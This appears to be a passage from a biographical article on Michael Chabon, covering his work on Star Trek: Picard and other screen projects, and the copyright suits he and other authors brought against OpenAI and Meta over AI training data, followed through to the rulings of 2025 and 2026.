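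His second short, "Q&A" (2019), shows Spock's first day on the *Enterprise*. Spock gets stuck in an elevator with the ship's first officer, asks her many questions and finds that they have a lot in common. Chabon wrote it at his dying father's bedside and published an essay about this in *The New Yorker* that November. Daily Star Trek News' *In "The Final Frontier", Michael Chabon tells of writing Star Trek* describes the essay, in which he imagines a conversation with his unconscious father about the show they both loved.

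### How he came to run *Star Trek: Picard*

Patrick Stewart had played Captain Jean-Luc Picard in *Star Trek: The Next Generation* and four films, and he felt he had finished with the character. Chabon was one of four writers who tried to change his mind, along with Goldsman, Kirsten Beyer and Alex Kurtzman, who ran the *Star Trek* series.

Accounts of how they persuaded Stewart to return differ a little. Goldsman told Rotten Tomatoes that Stewart turned them down in person and that they sent him 35 pages by Chabon anyway. In the Los Angeles Times' *How novelist Michael Chabon lured Patrick Stewart back to the 'Star Trek' universe* (2020), Stewart remembers asking for something on paper. He may have done both. In the same interview, Chabon could recall only the beginning of the document, in which Picard had long since retired and was road manager for a traveling theater company performing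 Samuel Beckett's *Krapp's Last Tape*. The play, about an old man who listens to recordings of his younger self, was a clever choice for an actor wary of repeating himself, but none of this material got into the series.

Kurtzman at first said that a group would oversee the series instead of a showrunner, the writer-producer in charge of day-to-day creative decisions. Although Chabon had never run a series, CBS gave him the job in June 2019, as *Michael Chabon Will Be the Showrunner of Star Trek: Picard* (2019) reported.

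He has a writing credit on eight of the ten episodes, one shared with Waldman, and rewrote most of the other writers' scripts to keep the tone consistent. He also wrote many pages of background on the Romulans, a secretive people whom earlier series had mostly treated as villains. He told the Los Angeles Times that he had never worked harder at anything. Before filming, he sometimes wrote for 24 hours at a stretch, and during filming he routinely worked 18-hour days.

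Chabon would have preferred to make a quieter show, without spaceships or gunfights, about Picard living on his vineyard and perhaps solving local mysteries, but he accepted that *Star Trek* fans were probably not ready for that. Stewart wanted the story to reflect the present, according to TrekToday's *Chabon: The Present Is The Future In Star Trek: Picard*. He had Brexit and the election of Donald Trump in mind, so the series shows the Federation, the usually generous alliance of planets that includes Earth, abandoning refugees.

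### The ban on synthetic life

The first season, which ran from January to March 2020, takes place in 2399. Years earlier, Picard had led an effort to evacuate the Romulans before their sun exploded. Artificial workers known as synths attacked the shipyards on Mars and destroyed the rescue fleet. Starfleet, the Federation's space service, then gave up the rescue. The Federation banned synths, and Picard resigned in protest.

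In the first episode, a young woman named Dahj asks Picard for help, and assassins kill her. She turns out to have been an android with an organic body, derived from Picard's old android crewmate Data, who died saving him. Picard sets out to find her twin, Soji, who believes she is human.

The ban also harms people who have nothing to do with synths. Two of Picard's oldest friends lost a son because the ban made the treatment he needed illegal. Picard also discovers that a secret Romulan order staged the attack on Mars to frighten the Federation into banning synths. The order had found an ancient warning about what advanced synthetic life would lead to.

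Near the end, one of the synths experiences the same warning and believes it is a message to synths from powerful beings who are offering to protect them by destroying organic life. With a Romulan fleet on its way to kill them all, the other synths agree to call for help, and Soji switches on the beacon. The Romulans' fear has nearly caused the catastrophe they wanted to prevent. Picard, who is dying of a brain disease, holds off the fleet until Starfleet arrives. Soji chooses to turn off the beacon and, like Zora in "Calypso", spares the humans in her power.

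Picard dies, but his friends move his mind into a synthetic body, which they call a golem. Chabon had used the golem legend in *Kavalier & Clay*. In TrekCore's *Star Trek: Picard Showrunner Michael Chabon Looks Back on Season 1* (2020), he says the writers planned Picard's death early on and discussed about 25 endings. The argument all season had been that synths "have the right to life and existence", he says, so Picard had to prove it with his life. He was talking about fictional sentient characters and did not extend the argument to real AI systems.

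The new body weakens the sacrifice, since Picard gets his life back almost at once. But it also makes him one of the beings he was defending, and the season balances his return with another death. Before he wakes, Picard meets a surviving copy of Data's consciousness in a simulation, which asks him to switch it off. Brent Spiner, who plays Data, had asked the writers not to undo the character's earlier death. Chabon started this farewell early in development and finished it the night before filming.

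While Chabon was making the season, his own father died. In NWPB's *First, Last And Always, I Am A Fan*, he told NPR that he never meant to put this into *Star Trek*, and only realized he had when the season was done.

### Reception and departure

The season set viewing records for CBS All Access, the streaming service that carried it, and won an Emmy for its prosthetic makeup. Critics generally liked it, especially Stewart's performance, but many found the story slow and overcomplicated. *Regrets, I've Had a Few* (2020), a review of the whole season on Tor.com, compared it to juggling a lot of hard-boiled eggs.

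Fans argued mostly about how dark *Picard* was. Chabon told the *Los Angeles Times* that *Star Trek* had always been about humanity's struggle to overcome the destructive parts of its nature, not about humanity becoming perfect. He gave another explanation in a *Variety* interview excerpted by TrekCore. Older *Star Trek* series also had characters with addictions or ugly tempers, he said, but they usually resolved everything within the hour. Viewers of *Picard* had to wait most of the season. He admitted that "deep wiring" in his own brain made him want *Star Trek* to be episodic too.

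This probably accounts for some of the complaints, but hardly for those about gore. One episode opens with criminals cutting the implants out of a character fans knew from an earlier series, a scene Chabon called "fairly gruesome". He told fans on Instagram that he was "not unambivalent about the violence", as quoted in ComicBook.com's *Star Trek: Picard Showrunner Responds to Concerns About Show's Violence and Darkness*.

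Chabon had arranged to step down before the first episode aired. He stayed on as an executive producer, and Goldsman took over for the second season and Terry Matalas for the third, according to the Television Academy's *Patrick Stewart*. Chabon helped plan the second season and said in March 2020 that he was writing two episodes of it, but all eight of his writing credits on the series are for the first season.

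In January 2020 Chabon told the Los Angeles Times that he wouldn't lose any novels to *Star Trek*. By March he said that a showrunner can't really do anything else, and that he couldn't run another season and also finish a novel. The second statement looks more realistic, since he has not published a new novel.

### *Unbelievable* and the *Kavalier & Clay* series

Chabon created *Unbelievable*, an eight-part Netflix drama, with Waldman and the screenwriter Susannah Grant, and has a writing credit on two episodes. Unlike his other screen work, which has elements of fantasy or nostalgia, the series dramatizes a true story that ProPublica and The Marshall Project reported. Police in Washington State charge a teenager with lying about being raped, while two detectives in Colorado track down the serial rapist who attacked her.

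He left *Picard* partly to return to *Kavalier & Clay*, this time as a television series. Den of Geek's *Star Trek: Picard Season 2: Michael Chabon to Step Down as Showrunner* describes the plan as part of a multi-year deal that he and Waldman signed with CBS, with Showtime committed to airing the series. NPR (2020) reported that the couple would write and run it together. A series would have had far more room than a film for such a long novel, but this one is not yet among his screen credits.

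## How did his books come to be cited in the suits against OpenAI and Meta?

Chabon and four other writers sued OpenAI on 8 September 2023 and Meta four days later, both in federal court in San Francisco. Their lawyers cited his books as examples of copyrighted work that the companies had used as training data, the text from which a language model learns. They had to infer this in OpenAI's case, partly from how well ChatGPT could discuss *The Amazing Adventures of Kavalier & Clay*. They had better evidence against Meta, which had named a dataset of pirated books as one of its sources.

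The other writers were the playwright David Henry Hwang, the novelist Matthew Klam, the journalist Rachel Louise Snyder and Ayelet Waldman. All five sued on their own behalf and for the proposed class. Meta declined to comment on the new suit, according to Insurance Journal's *Pulitzer Winner Chabon, Other Authors Sue Meta Over AI Program* (2023).

### Why language models learn from books

To train a language model, a company runs an enormous amount of text through it. The model predicts the next word of a passage, and the training software compares the prediction with the word that comes next in the text. The software slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the right word more likely. After a vast number of repetitions, the model can produce fluent text.

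Long books are useful for training language models because a word in one often depends on something pages earlier, such as who is speaking or who has died. OpenAI wrote in 2018 that books contain "long stretches of contiguous text", from which a model can learn to use distant information. EleutherAI, a research group that published a large collection of training data in 2020, included books for the same reason and because they help with "coherent storytelling".

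In July 2023, two months before the suits, Chabon signed an open letter to the heads of OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and other companies. The Authors Guild (2023), the main professional organization for American writers, wrote the letter and lists him among more than 15,000 signers, along with Margaret Atwood and Jonathan Franzen. The Guild wanted the companies to get permission before using copyrighted work and to pay writers for past and continuing use. It also wanted them to pay when AI output draws on a writer's work, even if the output breaks no law, though a copyright suit could hardly win payment for lawful output.

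The Guild objected to the companies' claim that their models merely "read" books, saying that the companies copy the texts into the software and reproduce them repeatedly. This is partly right, because a company has to copy a book to train a model on it, and models can memorize passages. But a trained model consists of numbers and does not store a library of complete books.

Chabon predicted in 2000 that he would end up screaming about artists' rights, so it is not surprising that he signed the letter. But the Guild wrote the letter and his lawyers wrote the complaints, and none of these documents contains his views on AI in his own words.

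### The complaint against OpenAI

The *Class Action Complaint* by the writers' lawyers, Muller, Clobes and Sweatman (2023), lists nine of Chabon's books. Seven are novels: *Kavalier & Clay*, *Gentlemen of the Road*, *Moonglow*, *The Mysteries of Pittsburgh*, *Telegraph Avenue*, *Wonder Boys* and *The Yiddish Policemen's Union*. The other two, *Kingdom of Olives and Ash* and *Fight of the Century*, are anthologies he edited with Waldman, and they are also on her list. These are weaker examples, since an anthology's editor normally owns the copyright only in the selection and in whatever he wrote himself. The lawyers did not mean the list to be complete, and they left out *Summerland*, *The Final Solution* and all his screenplays.

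The complaints also credit him with the Pulitzer, the Hugo, the Nebula, the Los Angeles Times Book Prize and the National Jewish Book Award. The Los Angeles prize is probably a mistake, since other records list him only as a finalist. This makes no legal difference, because copyright protection doesn't depend on a novel's quality.

Chabon's prizes helped suggest that books like his were especially valuable for training. His lawyers write that OpenAI "admitted" that such works offer the best examples of high-quality long-form writing, but the words they quote from OpenAI's 2018 paper are only about long stretches of text, not quality.

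Their main claim was direct copyright infringement, meaning that OpenAI had itself copied the books without permission. They added five secondary claims:

- Vicarious infringement: related OpenAI companies had profited from the copying and failed to stop it.
- Removal of copyright information: training had stripped out details such as titles and authors' names.
- Unfair competition: OpenAI had broken California's law on business practices.
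- Negligence: OpenAI had failed in a duty of care towards the writers.
- Unjust enrichment: OpenAI had made money from the books that it ought to give back.

The lawyers sued on behalf of everyone in the United States who owned the copyright in a written work used to train OpenAI's GPT models, a group they estimated at tens of thousands of people or more. They asked for a court order to stop the infringement and for damages, which can reach $150,000 for each willful infringement.

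OpenAI had not revealed which books it used, so the lawyers worked from the sizes of its datasets. It had trained its first GPT model on BookCorpus, a collection of about 7,000 self-published books. In 2020 it disclosed only that 16% of GPT-3's training data came from two collections of books from the internet, called Books1 and Books2. The lawyers calculated that Books1 was nine times the size of BookCorpus, or about 63,000 titles, and that Books2 was 42 times its size, or about 294,000 titles.

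The plaintiffs thought Books1 was probably Project Gutenberg, a free archive of books whose copyright has expired. They argued that Books2 could only have come from shadow libraries such as Library Genesis and Bibliotik, which distribute pirated books and papers.

The argument is plausible but loose. The title counts are right only if the books in the new collections were about as long, on average, as those in BookCorpus. The lawyers give the size of only one pirated collection, a copy of Bibliotik. It had nearly 200,000 books, about a third fewer than they estimated for Books2. Even if they were right about the kind of source, that would not show which of Chabon's books it contained. The figures also describe GPT-3, but ChatGPT by then ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI had published nothing about the dataset for GPT-4, citing competition and safety.

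### The ChatGPT test

The lawyers also cited ChatGPT's responses to prompts about each writer's work. According to the *Class Action Complaint*, it accurately summarized *The Amazing Adventures of Kavalier & Clay*. When asked for examples of trauma in the novel, it gave six, including the main character's "experiences in Europe" and the loss of his family. It also wrote a paragraph in the book's style that referred to "the weight of the world at war". The lawyers gave similar examples for the other four plaintiffs and argued that such detailed analysis was "only possible" if OpenAI had trained the model on the plaintiffs' works.

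This goes too far, at least for *Kavalier & Clay*. The novel was a bestseller that won the Pulitzer, and reviewers, teachers and reading groups had been describing it for more than twenty years. The lawyers themselves point out that OpenAI trained GPT-3 on huge collections of web pages. A model trained on those pages alone could probably have summarized the plot. It could also have given the loss of Joe's family as an example of trauma, since almost any account of the book mentions that loss.

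The imitation is even weaker evidence. Its one quoted phrase is not distinctive, and ChatGPT's paragraph in the style of a Waldman novel contains a similar one, the "weight of her daughter's absence". This looks more like a stock phrase of ChatGPT's than something it learned from either writer.

A better test would have used material found only in the book. The lawyers could have asked about a minor scene that reviewers never mention, or given ChatGPT half a sentence from the middle of a chapter to see whether it produced the rest word for word. They could also have asked the same questions about a comparable novel they knew was not in the training data. They describe no such tests.

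None of this rules out that OpenAI used the novel. The weakness mattered little at first, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a complaint assumes that the facts alleged in it are true.

Copyright protects an author's expression but not themes or a general style, so a summary or an imitation does not necessarily infringe it. ChatGPT's answers were therefore useful mainly as evidence that OpenAI had copied the books during training. But the lawyers also claimed that ChatGPT and everything it wrote were derivative works, which are new works based on older ones, as the film of *Wonder Boys* is based on the novel. On that theory, even a recipe from ChatGPT would infringe the copyright in Chabon's novels.

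### Books3 and the complaint against Meta

The Meta suit was about Llama, Meta's series of language models. The plaintiffs' lawyers had to guess much less than in the OpenAI suit, because Meta published a table of the training data when it introduced the first Llama model in February 2023. The table listed 85 gigabytes of books from two sources, Project Gutenberg and a dataset called Books3.

Books3 was part of the Pile, a collection that EleutherAI published in 2020. EleutherAI openly described Books3 as derived from a copy of the shadow library Bibliotik. Shawn Presser, who assembled Books3, said it was "all of Bibliotik" and contained 196,640 books. Anyone could download it until late 2023, so authors could check whether it included their books. Gizmodo reported that, according to the suit, it included a significant number of Chabon's.

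This is far better evidence than the ChatGPT test because it connects particular books to a dataset that Meta had said in print it used. For Llama 2, released in July 2023, the lawyers again had to rely on inference, because Meta withheld the sources "for competitive reasons".

The later *First Consolidated Amended Complaint* by Saveri, Zirpoli, Young and colleagues (2023) also suggests that Meta knew the risk. It quotes messages that Tim Dettmers, a Meta researcher, posted on EleutherAI's public chat server. He was interested in using the Pile and asked whether all of it was legally safe. In December 2020 he reported that Meta's lawyers had "recommended to avoid" Books3, but Meta trained the first Llama model on it two years later.

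The messages embarrass Meta but do not prove that the training was illegal. In the same conversation, a researcher affiliated with EleutherAI called the question a legal gray area and thought there was a strong case that training was allowed, even on Books3.

### The rulings and Chabon's withdrawal

On 5 October 2023 five more authors joined the OpenAI suit: Ta-Nehisi Coates, Junot Díaz, Andrew Sean Greer, Laura Lippman and Jacqueline Woodson. Muller's *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023) still lists Chabon first. The five also joined the Meta suit, whose docket on PacerMonitor lists all ten plaintiffs.

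The first important ruling came in an earlier case against Meta, brought by the comedian Sarah Silverman and the novelists Richard Kadrey and Christopher Golden. On 20 November 2023 Judge Vince Chhabria granted Meta's motion to dismiss most of their claims. *Court Grants Motion To Dismiss in Kadrey AI Training Data Case* (Levi, Ghaemmaghami and Morgan, 2023) explains that he let the plaintiffs try again with most of the dismissed claims but left little hope for some of their theories. According to Knowing Machines' *Chabon v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, the dismissal also applied to Chabon's suit against Meta, which included the derivative-work theory and the same kinds of secondary claims as his suit against OpenAI.

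The main claim survived. The court merged Chabon's Meta case into Kadrey's and closed the separate docket on 7 December. Four days later the thirteen authors, still including Chabon, filed the *First Consolidated Amended Complaint*, which claimed only that Meta had infringed their copyrights by copying their books to train Llama.

The OpenAI litigation went much the same way. On 12 February 2024 Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín ruled on two earlier suits, one led by the novelist Paul Tremblay and the other by Silverman, that made claims similar to Chabon's. She dismissed most of the secondary claims, according to the law firm Akin's *More Allegations Against OpenAI Dismissed*, but kept part of the unfair competition claim. OpenAI had not asked her to dismiss the direct infringement claims. Howard and Russell (2024), in *Tremblay v. OpenAI, Inc*, explain that the negligence claim failed because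 the plaintiffs had not shown that OpenAI had a legal duty to safeguard their books.

Martínez-Olguín also combined the two suits with Chabon's. On 30 July she dismissed what was left of the unfair competition claim, because federal copyright law overrides state claims that amount to the same complaint (Akin, *Unfair Competition Claims Dismissed from OpenAI Copyright Case*, 2024). In both sets of cases, the authors now relied on claims of direct infringement.

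By then Chabon had left the Meta case. Akin's *Further Consolidation of Meta Copyright Cases in California* (2024) reports that by 5 July 2024 he and several other plaintiffs had voluntarily dismissed their claims with prejudice, which bars them from bringing the same claims again. One of the others was Mike Huckabee, a former governor of Arkansas, who had sued Meta separately. Akin gives no reason for the withdrawals.

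The withdrawal that Akin reports was only from the Meta suit, so it is unclear whether or when Chabon also left the OpenAI suit. The name *Chabon v. OpenAI* still appeared in reports after July 2024, but a case can keep its title after the person it is named for withdraws.

### Fair use and the cases that continued

On 25 June 2025 Chhabria ruled that Meta's training on the remaining plaintiffs' books was fair use, an exception in copyright law that allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh four factors, the last of which is the effect on the market for the original work. In a passage quoted by Sookman (2025), Chhabria called Meta's use "highly transformative", meaning its purpose was very different from the books' purpose. The plaintiffs therefore had to win decisively on market harm, which they failed to do.

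The ruling covered thirteen authors, the same number as in December 2023 but not the same people. PBS lists Hwang, Klam and Snyder, three of the five plaintiffs in Chabon's original suit. Chabon and Waldman are not on the list, and Lysa TerKeurst and Christopher Farnsworth have been added.

Chhabria stressed that because this was not a class action, his ruling affected only the rights of these thirteen plaintiffs, not those of the "countless others" whose books Meta had used. Most of those others could still sue, but Chabon could not bring back the claims he had dropped.

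The remaining authors are still suing Meta over how it obtained and shared the books. In the *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026), filed that June, they argue that Meta downloaded pirated copies through a file-sharing network and passed the books on to other users in the process. The statement lists Hwang, Klam and Snyder among the plaintiffs, but not Chabon.

In April 2025 a judicial panel sent about a dozen copyright suits against OpenAI, including the one filed as *Chabon v. OpenAI*, to Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan for pretrial work. The Authors Guild (2026) and its fellow plaintiffs asked him on 4 September 2026 to decide the main issues without a trial. OpenAI and its co-defendant, Microsoft, argue that training is fair use because models learn from the works instead of reproducing them. The publishers who are also suing say training is unlicensed copying that creates competing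 products.

Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside groups on 6 November, as Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*. He had not ruled on fair use as of 11 November.
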